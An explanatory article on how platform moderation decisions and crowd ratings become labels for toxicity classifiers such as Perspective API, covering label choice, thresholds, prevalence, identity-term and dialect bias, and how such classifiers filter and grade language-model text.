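# Content-moderation decisions as training data for classifiers of AI output

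## How a moderation decision becomes a training label

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and product listings may stay on an online service under its rules, and what happens to people who break those rules. Large platforms record these decisions, and engineers use the records to train classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to be abusive or to break a rule. Researchers have built similar classifiers from crowd ratings, which are judgements by paid annotators that have no effect on the text or its author. *Venire* (2024), a paper on a review system for community moderators, treats the source of the training data as one of the main differences between moderation tools.

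Developers now also use some of these classifiers to sort the text that language models learn from and to score what the models write. A moderator's ruling on a comment can therefore affect, several steps later, what a chatbot may say. The example below uses a single invented comment to show these steps.

### One comment and its record

Ana and Ben belong to the same cycling club. Ana posts her ride time on a large social platform, and Ben comments, "Useless. Next week I'm pushing you in the canal."

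The platform stores the comment's text, author, time and thread, and a model scores the comment. On Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it, sends it to a human reviewer or does nothing (Meta, 2022). Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the usual rule for that second step. The system removes posts that score above a fixed upper threshold and keeps those that score below a fixed lower one, both without human review, and sends only the rest to a person. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.95 and Ben's comment scores 0.4, the comment stays up and the enforcement log records a score but no decision.

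Almost no posts reach a human reviewer. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when users made 60 billion posts a month and the company had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

A stranger reports Ben's comment as bullying. The log records the report, its stated reason and its time, and the comment joins a queue. According to a November 2024 page, Meta prioritizes this work by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Ben's comment has had four views, so it waits two days.

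A reviewer then opens the comment. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of a rule that needs extra context, because it "often reflects the nature of personal relationships". The reviewer sees a man threatening to push a woman into a canal and no sign that they are friends, and decides that the comment breaks the bullying rule. The log now holds a moderation decision, with the rule, the reviewer and the time.

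The platform then decides what to do about the violation. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) defines a verdict as a decision on whether content breaks a policy, and treats the choice of action as a separate decision that depends on context. Here the platform removes the comment and, because Ben had a warning in the spring, bars him from commenting for seven days. It logs both actions.

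Ben appeals and explains that Ana is a friend. A second reviewer restores the comment and lifts the restriction. The log now contains both the original decision and its reversal.

Platforms rarely show outsiders such a log, but the EU's Digital Services Act makes them publish part of it by sending a "statement of reasons" to a public database when they restrict content or accounts. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out fields for who or what prompted the decision, whether software detected the content, whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated, the legal or contractual ground, the category, the facts relied on, and the restriction and its dates. It has no field for the text of the post, a decision to leave something up, or the outcome of an appeal. The database could therefore record Ben's removal but not his successful appeal. Nobody could train a text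 classifier from the database alone, because it lacks the texts. Platforms have the texts and can train one, and Meta reports that it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology.

### From the record to a classifier

A standard classifier trains on pairs of texts and labels. The engineer exports rows from the log, keeps the text of each comment, and reduces the rest of the row to a binary label (1 for violating, 0 for not violating). This requires a rule, and several reasonable rules produce different labels in Ben's case.

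| Rule for making the label | Label for Ben's comment |
|---|---|
| Did any reviewer ever find a violation? | 1 |
| Is the comment on the platform today? | 0 |
| Was the comment down when the engineer exported the data, before the appeal? | 1 |
| Leave out every case that went to appeal | no example |

Whichever rule the engineer picks, the training pair contains only the comment's nine words and their label. It leaves out the stranger's report, the warning in the spring, and Ben and Ana's friendship, which is why the second reviewer restored the comment. If the label is 0, the classifier learns to treat this wording as acceptable, even when it comes from someone's stalker.

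The engineer also needs examples of acceptable text. These can be comments that a reviewer approved or content that no one reviewed, which is far easier to get but much less certain to be acceptable.

Labels also go out of date, because each one records a judgement under the rules of its time. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify note in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) that relabelling old data after a change of guidelines is often impractical. Lu, Li and colleagues report in *CaseLaw* (2026) that 20 expert moderators at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, labelled 50,000 posts under a rule about hostility between men and women. A revision of the rule then changed the labels of 10,000 of those posts. The average precision of a model fine-tuned on the task fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

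During training, the model outputs a probability that the text in each pair is violating, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, used cross-entropy, a common loss function. For a binary label, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave that label a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it gave 0.2. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average loss. The formula has no term for whether the moderator was right, so a wrong label affects the weights as much as a correct one.

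The trained model returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a violation. Take 10,000 comments of which 100 are personal attacks. The prevalence of attacks, their share of all comments, is 1%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. Moving the threshold trades one for the other:

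| Threshold | Comments flagged | Attacks among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| Middle | 100 | 63 | 63% | 63% |
| Low | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 90% |

The middle row matches a real case, in which Wulczyn and colleagues measured precision and recall of 0.63 each at a threshold of 0.425, with attacks making up about 1% of comments. They chose that threshold because they wanted to count attacks. The 37 harmless comments flagged by mistake offset the 37 attacks missed, so the number of flags is a good estimate of the number of attacks. A platform that deletes comments automatically would probably want the high threshold, while one that only passes flagged comments to a reviewer could accept the low one.

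Precision also depends on prevalence. If the same classifier runs at the middle threshold on 10,000 comments, half of them attacks, it catches 3,150 attacks and wrongly flags about 19 of the 5,000 harmless comments. Precision rises from 63% to over 99%, although the classifier has not improved. Training data usually contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary traffic, because a model needs many examples of them to learn from. Wulczyn and colleagues found that only 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments were attacks, so they added comments that blocked users had written around the time of their blocks, of which 16.9% were attacks. They then used random comments to set the threshold. An engineer who tests only on cases from a review queue, where suspicious material collects, will overestimate the classifier's precision on ordinary traffic.

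### Where the classifier meets a language model

The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It will stay in service until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study it.

Developers can use a classifier before they train a language model, by scoring the text they have collected and removing what the classifier flags. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective this way. The model is never trained on the text that the classifier wrongly flags, and people examining the finished model can't easily tell what is missing.

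The classifier can also shape the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a developer can use the classifier's score as a reward, so that the model learns to produce text that scores well. Or the developer can use labels to steer which words the model picks as it writes. Hartmann and colleagues report that DExperts, a method of controlled generation, relied on Perspective for labels.

Once the model is in use, an output classifier can score each reply before the user sees it and block those that score too high. An error either denies one user an answer or lets one bad answer through. Newer "guard models" such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the policy choose the definition.

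Finally, testers use classifiers to grade a model's replies to a large set of prompts, and report how many score above a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, about twice as many as used it for filtering. They found the thresholds were often arbitrary and unreported.

Language models have begun to replace older classifiers in some of this work, and they need fewer labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), from Meta AI, turned general-purpose models into policy classifiers and reported up to 100 times the data efficiency of ordinary supervised training. It considers a platform that must check both users' posts and AI-generated content. Palla and colleagues describe systems that put the policy in the prompt and need no training set. They note that checking whether the model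 has understood the policy still often means comparing its decisions with human labels, so past moderation decisions remain useful for evaluation.

### The case for reuse

Moderation logs have several advantages over invented examples and crowd ratings. The cases come from actual users, with the misspellings, slang and half-veiled insults that a researcher inventing examples would miss. Reviewers are also trained. Meta gives its reviewers at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practice on a simulated review system and regular coaching, while Wulczyn and colleagues' annotators had to pass a ten-question test, and the researchers admit they knew little about them. Reviewers apply a written rule, so a label can be traced to a specific clause, whereas an annotator asked "is this an attack?" must largely decide what counts as an attack. Nobody appeals against a crowd rating, but Ben had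 a reason to object to the moderation decision because it removed his comment and stopped him from commenting for a week.

Moderation produces more labels than any research budget could buy. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. If tired reviewers make occasional random mistakes in both directions, a model trained on millions of cases can still learn the underlying pattern, but more data doesn't correct a mistake that every reviewer makes.

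The headline number overstates how useful the log is for training, though. The most common categories in the Commission's count include unsafe products and consumer information, which matter more for a marketplace than for a chatbot. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, and *Trading nuance for scale*, which analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that these platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. A classifier trained on automated decisions learns to copy an earlier program. Engineers can filter out these decisions because the record marks them, but doing so removes much of the data. The human share may shrink further. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests.

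### Seven premises

All of this makes a log a detailed record of what a platform did, but using that record to judge an AI system's writing requires an argument with seven premises.

1. **The label measures whether text is unacceptable.** The reviewer answered a narrower question, whether Ben's comment broke the bullying rule on that platform that week.
2. **What the platform did not act on is acceptable.** Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that moderators warned or blocked the author within a week after only 17.9% of personal attacks on Wikipedia in 2015. If the label came from warnings and blocks, most attacks would count as fine.
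3. **The mix of cases in the log reflects the mix of violations.** Platforms choose what to look for and what to review first, and Meta's ranking by severity and spread is openly such a choice.
4. **Reviewers decide carefully and alike.** Ben's comment should get the same ruling at the end of a long shift as at the start, and from any colleague with the same information.
5. **Appeals remove the mistakes.** Ben appealed. Had he shrugged and waited out the week, the first decision would have stood and gone into the training data as a 1.
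6. **Different sanctions reduce to yes or no.** A demotion, an age restriction, a removal and a permanent ban all become the same digit.
7. **What a platform forbids in a post is what an AI should not write.** Ben's joke was harmless because Ana knows him, and a chatbot that wrote it to her would have no such excuse. In the other direction, a chatbot can give dangerous advice in perfectly courteous prose that no bullying rule touches.

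How much each premise matters depends on how the classifier is used. A developer who filters human posts out of a training corpus applies the classifier to the kind of text it learned from, and needs the seventh premise only to expect that the filtering will produce a better-behaved model. A tester who uses the same classifier to grade chatbot replies relies on that premise for every grade.

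## Wikipedia ratings and the Perspective API

Paying people to rate comments seems to avoid several of these premises. The researcher chooses the comments, every comment gets a rating, and nobody has to convert a seven-day restriction into a 0 or a 1. Perspective grew out of research on personal attacks in Wikipedia by Wulczyn and colleagues at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. Crowdworkers supplied all the labels, but the researchers used Wikipedia's moderation records to choose most of the comments they rated.

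### Sampling the talk pages

Every Wikipedia article and user page has a talk page, where editors discuss the text and sometimes insult each other. Editors tend to delete insults quickly, so a copy of the current talk pages would miss many of them. To recover deleted comments, Wulczyn and colleagues compared each version of a page in the revision history with the previous one and extracted the text each edit added. They got 95 million pieces of text. About a third came from bots or administrative templates, and removing those left 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015.

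They drew 37,611 of these at random for the crowdworkers to rate. Only 0.9%, about 340 comments, were attacks, too few to teach a model the many ways people abuse each other. They also added 78,126 comments from users blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around every block. Of these, 16.9%, or roughly 13,200, were attacks.

The block record supplied about two-thirds of the comments and more than 97% of the attacks. Crowdworkers decided each label, so if an administrator blocked someone unfairly, they could mark all five comments as harmless. They marked 83% of the block sample that way. But the administrators' decisions largely determined whose attacks the model would learn from. In 2015, administrators acted on fewer than a fifth of attacks, and they were more likely to block users who had made many attacks or been blocked before. The sample therefore leans toward repeat offenders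 and probably toward the kinds of abuse administrators notice. An insult of a kind they usually let pass could enter the sample only as one of the 340 random attacks or alongside a more blatant attack by the same person.

### The question and the raters

Each rater saw a comment and the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" There were five possible answers: an attack on the recipient ("you suck"), an attack on a third party ("Bob sucks"), an attack that the comment reports or quotes ("Bob said Henri sucks"), some other kind of attack, or no attack. The study used only whether the rater saw an attack.

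Wulczyn and colleagues had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent data, but the question they chose isn't necessarily the one closest to Wikipedia's own policy on personal attacks.

At least ten people from a pool of 4,053 rated each comment. An entry test excluded anyone who scored below 70%, about the bottom 2%, and further test questions made up a tenth of the later work.

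The raters still often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. *D*ₒ is how often two ratings of the same comment differ, and *D*ₑ is how often two ratings picked from anywhere in the data would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wulczyn and colleagues got 0.45, which they describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of online abuse.

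Suppose that 12% of all ratings were "attack". With an alpha of 0.45, two ratings of the same comment would differ about 12% of the time, compared with about 21% for two ratings picked at random. Ratings of the same comment would therefore agree about 88% of the time, but most of that agreement would come from comments like "Thanks, fixed the date" that nobody would call an attack, and alpha corrects for these easy cases.

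### Soft labels and majority labels

When raters disagree, the engineer has to choose how to label the comment. If seven of ten raters call Ben's comment about the canal an attack, the engineer can use the majority label, 1, or the soft label, 0.7, which is the fraction who called it an attack.

Soft labels train a model to predict the share of raters who would see an attack, while majority labels train it to predict whether most of them would. For a soft label *q*, the cross-entropy loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's predicted probability of an attack. This loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so if 70% of raters saw an attack in a comment, the best prediction is 0.7. With the majority label, which is 1 for the same comment, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1.

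Wulczyn and colleagues compared the two on two logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each feature of the text, and two small neural networks. In each pair, one model used words as features and the other used short runs of characters. The researchers measured performance with AUC and Spearman correlation, both on a scale where 100 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so guessing gives 50. Spearman correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of comments matches their ranking by the share of raters who saw an attack.

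| Model | AUC, majority labels | AUC, soft labels | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

The gain in Spearman correlation is large but unsurprising, since the models trained on majority labels were not trained on the shares that this measure tests. The gain in AUC is more interesting, because AUC tests how well a model predicts the majority's verdict, and the models trained on majority labels did slightly worse at this than the others. The differences are small, and for one design the gain is only 0.06 points.

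Wulczyn and colleagues' intuition for why soft labels would help predict the majority is that a comment all ten raters call an attack probably differs in kind from one that six of them do, and the majority label erases the difference. Majority labels also depend more on which raters happen to be chosen. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment an attack, a group of ten will have a majority the other way about one time in six and will tie about one time in five. A different ten people can therefore flip the majority label from 1 to 0, while the soft label might only move from 0.6 to 0.4. Close votes produce the least reliable majority labels, yet training on these labels pushes a model toward certainty on close votes just as it does on unanimous ones.

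An enforcement log usually can't provide soft labels, because most cases have only one reviewer. If the log holds a single decision on Ben's comment, the engineer can't tell whether nine of the reviewer's colleagues would have agreed with it or only five.

### How many raters the model is worth

The researchers wanted the model to stand in for crowdworkers on all 63 million comments, so they asked how large a group of crowdworkers it could replace. They took 8,000 comments, half from each sample, and collected 20 ratings for each. They split each comment's ratings at random into two groups of ten and treated one group as the truth. They averaged between one and ten ratings from the other group to get a prediction, and compared the accuracy of these predictions with the model's. They ran this procedure 25 times and averaged the results.

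| Who predicts the verdict of ten raters | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 raters | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 raters | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 raters | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| The model | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The model matches a group of five raters on AUC and falls between groups of three and five on Spearman correlation. Wulczyn and colleagues claim only that it matches three raters, the largest group in the table that it beats on both measures. They tested their best logistic regression, although the neural network had done slightly better in the earlier comparison.

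Ties between comments lower results on both measures, which gives the model an advantage over human raters that has little to do with judgement. A single rater can only answer yes or no, and three raters can produce only four different averages, so many comments tie. The model can give almost every comment its own score.

A more serious limit is that this test treats another group of crowdworkers' ratings as the truth, so a model that shares their blind spots will do well. Wulczyn and colleagues admit that their raters may understand "personal attack" differently from the Wikipedia community, and they ask who should define the truth in that case, a question that ten more raters from the same pool wouldn't answer.

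### From personal attacks to toxicity

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and used toxicity, a broader category than personal attacks. The comment "This article is garbage" might well count as toxic even though it attacks nobody. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe how raters rated each comment's toxicity as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic".

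Jigsaw first applied the idea to Wikipedia. According to its *Research* page, 5,000 crowdworkers rated about 160,000 talk-page comments, and the results became the data for a public competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. The second competition used a much larger collection from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), these comments had appeared on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan and colleagues count 1.8 million comments with toxicity ratings, 8% of them toxic, and about 450,000 for which raters also recorded any mention of gender, religion, race, sexual orientation or disability.

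The Civil Comments data store each rating as the share of raters who chose it, so anyone can train on soft labels. Jigsaw later released the individual ratings too, from almost 9,000 people. Most comments had three to ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. With three raters, a soft label can take only four values, so it is much coarser than in the Wikipedia data. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* converted the shares to majority labels for its analysis.

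Entrants in a third competition, in 2020, had to build a model that worked in several languages, but the training data were all in English and many entrants resorted to machine translation. Jigsaw's own multilingual model followed, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The model reads text as raw bytes instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary, which helps with spellings like "1d!ot" that a vocabulary-based model may not recognise. It first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, half of it from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages and half from the wider web. It then trained on 38 million records with human toxicity labels. Averaged over twelve languages, it reached an AUC of 0.919, against 0.840 for an older type of model that Jigsaw had tailored to comments, though the older model was slightly better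 in English. Jigsaw began using the new model for ten additional languages in December 2021.

The 38 million records came from Perspective's own traffic. Clients sent comments to be scored, and Jigsaw kept those whose senders hadn't opted out of storage. Human annotators labelled the comments, and translation extended the set to more languages. The text now depended on what clients such as publishers and game platforms wanted scored, instead of on Wikipedia's block log, so a forum that never used Perspective contributed nothing.

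Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first and to approve those most likely to pass. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used them to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator. Because Perspective was trained on crowd ratings, those ratings could contribute to a player's ban. If FACEIT's bans later served as training labels, a new classifier would learn the crowdworkers' idea of toxicity from labels that appeared to be the platform's own decisions.

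### What raters judged and what the score means

Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment requires it to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to raters required only one of these two conditions. Raters could therefore mark a curt "Wrong again, as usual" in an argument about tax policy as toxic because it is rude, even though it is unlikely to make anyone leave and so doesn't meet the published definition. As a result, the model learned a broader category than the one described to users.

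The part about leaving is awkward because raters have to predict how strangers will behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Toxicity may drive some people away but keep others reading.

Perspective gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set in which half of the comments were toxic, and they don't correspond to the share of people who would object, to how severe a comment is, or to how common toxicity is in a real forum. Hartmann and colleagues reject reading a score of 0.8 as "eight in ten people would find this toxic". Scores from a model trained on soft labels ought to have that meaning, and VentureBeat's article on the Civil Comments release describes the idea in those terms.

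The even split greatly affects how likely a comment with a given score is to be toxic. If, generously, 80% of comments scoring 0.8 in the balanced set are toxic, the odds of toxicity are 4 to 1. In a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, as in the Civil Comments data, those odds are multiplied by 8/92, which gives about 0.35 to 1, so only about 26% of comments with that score would be toxic. In a forum where 1% are toxic, the figure is 4%. A developer who picks 0.8 as a threshold without knowing how common toxicity is in their own data can't tell what share of comments with that score are toxic.

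Perspective scores text without information about who wrote it or to whom. It read only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that Talas and Hutchings reported in 2023 and that Hartmann and colleagues say is undocumented. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so a text's score could change from one year to the next.

### Identity terms and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in their tests, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

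This can happen even if every label is correct. In the Civil Comments data, raters found 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, because people often use words for gay people as insults. A model can reduce its average loss by raising the score of any comment that contains "gay", including harmless ones. Sampling comments made around blocks would tend to make the problem worse, since abusive users' comments don't represent how people generally use the word.

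To correct this, Jigsaw added harmless comments containing the affected words to the training data until comments with those words were toxic no more often than others. Borkan and colleagues tested the result by comparing the first and sixth versions of the toxicity model on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. For each identity term, they estimated the chance that a harmless sentence with the term gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it, a chance that is 1 for a perfect model.

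| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

For "homosexual", the first version did worse than chance. The sixth is a clear improvement, but a measure that compares harmless sentences only with each other shows a remaining bias. In both versions, a harmless sentence with "gay" got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time. Retraining had moved most of these sentences below the toxic ones, but not down to the level of other harmless ones. Someone who uses a high threshold may never notice the difference, but a low threshold set to clean a training corpus will still remove more harmless sentences about gay people than about anybody else.

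The scores improved less on real comments, and mostly on those under 100 characters, where the imbalance had been worst and Jigsaw had added most of its new examples. The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths. Scores for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as black and Asian people, didn't improve even in short comments.

Lees and colleagues found the same fault in Korean and Japanese. Their model scored harmless sentences containing the word for "homosexual" so high for toxicity that it did no better than chance at ranking them below toxic sentences without the word. They concluded that the model needed further work.

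Dialect is probably a harder problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019) among the studies that found classifiers flagging African-American English too often, and they report the same pattern in Perspective. The model could be wrong about "gay" even if its labels were right, but the labels for dialect are themselves suspect, since a rater who doesn't speak the dialect may take friendly banter for abuse. A model that learns accurately from that rater's labels will repeat the mistake. Adding more comments labeled by the same raters wouldn't help, so one would need different raters or different instructions.

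Jigsaw was fairly open about this. It published the early failures, built the second Kaggle competition around them, and released the individual Civil Comments ratings so that others could study disagreement between raters. A later study on Jigsaw's list found that raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they rated comments about identity groups, and compared models trained on ratings from different groups of raters. But Jigsaw did not document who had rated the data for the production model. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure the bias against dialect but can't tell whether it comes from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts. They add that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much, and that closed competitors may be no better.

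### The shutdown

Jigsaw accepted requests for Perspective API access and larger quotas until February 2026, and the service ends on 31 December. In its closure notice, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with migration.

The public training data will remain available. The crowd ratings from Wikipedia are on the research repository figshare as *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Personal Attacks* and *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Toxicity*. Both include some demographic information about the raters, so researchers can at least check whether different groups rated these comments differently. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a copy of the Wikipedia competition data free of copyright restrictions, and Jigsaw's page links to a TensorFlow copy of Civil Comments.

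Many of the scores will also remain available. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and published scores for 5.9 million texts, including most of Civil Comments. They recorded the time of each query because they had no version number to record. Their archive doesn't include the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

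Jigsaw has not released the Perspective model. The nearest open substitute is Detoxify, which was trained on data from the three Kaggle competitions and so learned the same concept of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and according to its documentation it scores swearing as toxic regardless of intent. Lees and colleagues describe the 38 million labelled records as proprietary, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the rating guidelines. Unless Jigsaw does so, nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for new text, including chatbot output, after December 2026.

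## Classifiers trained on moderators' own removals

Perspective's toxicity score is based on crowdworkers' answers to a question about each comment. A classifier can also learn from moderators' removals. This saves the cost of raters, but the model then has to predict removals made for any reason, including many reasons unrelated to rudeness.

### Gazzetta's accepted and rejected comments

In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) released 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports portal, with the site's decision to accept or reject each one. Gazzetta had two full-time moderators, and some journalists occasionally helped. The moderators rejected 34% of the 1.45 million comments in the training set.

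The best model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a comment one word at a time. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the words most relevant to the decision. The model reached an AUC of 79.6 on Gazzetta and 97.7 on the Wikipedia personal attacks dataset. Wulczyn and colleagues' older system had a similar gap, scoring 72.1 on Gazzetta and 96.7 on Wikipedia, so the new design wasn't the cause. Gazzetta's comments are in Greek and usually shorter, which may explain part of the gap. The labels also differ, since each Wikipedia label combines answers from at least ten people, while each Gazzetta label records one decision.

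Pavlopoulos and colleagues then had five annotators judge 1,500 of the test comments again. The moderators had rejected 29% of these, and the annotators rejected 22%. The researchers attribute the difference to Gazzetta sometimes telling its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events. The model was trained on the moderators' decisions but predicted the annotators' decisions better, with an AUC of 84.7 against 79.7 on the same comments. A majority vote of five people is more consistent than one person's decision, and a comment's text doesn't show whether the moderators were under stricter orders that day.

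The researchers wanted software to decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Moderators were baffled when asked to choose score thresholds, so the team asked them instead what share of comments they could check by hand. A search then finds the two thresholds that leave this share in the middle and give the highest value of

*F* = 5*RA* / (4*R* + *A*)

Here *R* is the share of the software's rejections that were correct, and *A* is the share of its acceptances that were correct. The formula gives *A* more weight, so *F* is 0.82 when *R* is 0.6 and *A* is 0.9, but 0.64 when the two values are swapped. The team chose this weighting because moderators worried more about letting abuse through than about rejecting harmless comments.

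When the software handled half of the comments, *R* and *A* were both at least 0.85. When it handled all of them, *R* fell as low as 0.56. Measured against the five annotators' judgments, *R* fell to 0.48, which means the annotators would have accepted more than half of the comments that the software rejected. The software was trained to the site's stricter standard, and the search for thresholds biased it further toward rejection.

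*Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings* (2017), a follow-up on the same comments, added information about who wrote each comment and grouped users by how often moderators had rejected their comments. This makes sense on a site with regular commenters, but the same sentence can then get different scores depending on who posts it.

### Newspapers that recorded the rule

Gazzetta's labels don't include the reason for a rejection, but two Croatian daily newspapers, 24sata and Večernji List, recorded why they rejected comments. For *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources*, Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues collected more than 60 million comments from these two papers and from Eesti Ekspress, an Estonian weekly that recorded only whether its moderators had blocked a comment.

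24sata's moderators assigned each blocked comment to one of eight rules. The table shows how often they used each rule in the 2019 training data and the share of blocked test comments under each rule that the best classifier caught. The classifier had learned only to tell blocked comments from the rest.

| 24sata's rule | Share of blocked comments | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, spam, off-topic, copyright, other disallowed content | 49% | 64% |
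| Abuse of users, authors or people in the news; arguing with administrators | 38% | 72% |
| False information and trolling | 6% | 55% |
| Hate speech | 4% | 72% |
| Vulgarity | 2% | 88% |
| Wrong language or script, or all capitals | 0.8% | 37% |
| Obscenity and personal information | under 0.1% | too few to tell |
| Threats | under 0.1% | too few to tell |

Hate speech, vulgarity and threats together make up about 6% of the blocked comments. Even the large category of abuse includes comments from people who merely argued with an administrator. Some of the other rules protect the publisher. Copyright infringement can lead to a legal claim, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues mention that news portals risk fines if they host comments that encourage illegal acts. The rule on language and capitals concerns format. Simple code could enforce much of it, but the classifier missed most of the comments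 blocked under this rule.

At Večernji List, 57% of the blocked comments in the training data fell under the rule against using several accounts. Such a comment may be entirely polite, because the moderators blocked it for something they knew about the author. A classifier given only the text can link the block only to the wording. At Gazzetta, by contrast, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that spam was extremely rare. The same binary label therefore means quite different things at the three sites.

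Shekhar and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each word as separate evidence, to see which words counted most. For 24sata, the strongest signs of a blocked comment were web addresses, words about work and earnings, and sums of money. Swear words were weaker signs. The Croatian words for "swastika" and "terrorism" were among the thousand strongest signs of an acceptable comment, presumably because readers use them when they discuss the news. A chatbot's helpful answer about monthly wages in euros would share many words with 24sata's blocked comments.

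The best classifier used multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in 104 languages. On test sets with equal numbers of blocked and unblocked comments, it was right 76% of the time for 24sata, 70% for Večernji List and 68% for Eesti Ekspress. But 24sata's moderators blocked only 7.8% of comments in 2019. Shekhar and colleagues estimate that at this rate the classifier would catch 67% of the comments that needed blocking, while 73% of the comments it blocked would be ones the moderators had left up.

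The classifier's performance across years also varied by rule. It was trained on comments from 2019 and caught 64% of that year's comments under the advertising and off-topic rule, but only 52% of those from 2016. It did slightly better on hate speech and vulgarity from 2016 than from 2019. The difference between the rules may be because advertisements change faster than insults.

Shekhar and colleagues suspected that the labels caused some of the classifier's errors. They took about 350 comments on which the classifier had disagreed with 24sata's moderators and asked the moderators to judge them again. Of the 244 comments they had originally blocked, the moderators cleared 120 and blocked 124 again, citing a different rule for 81 of those 124. Of the 101 they had originally left up, they now blocked 19.

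The sample contains only disputed cases, so the results don't mean that 24sata's moderators would reverse half of all their decisions. The recorded rule often changed even when the decision stayed the same, so an engineer can't clean up the record just by sorting it by rule. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that carefully annotated datasets for each kind of abuse might produce a more accurate tool than moderation records, although no such datasets existed in Croatian or Estonian.

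### The New York Times attributes

Applying The New York Times's own standard for comments took time. In 2016 the paper could open comments on only about 10% of its articles, according to *New York Times*, a Google blog post on the newspaper's use of Perspective. Comments that the paper's moderators had tagged became the training data for a set of experimental Perspective attributes, separate from the toxicity score.

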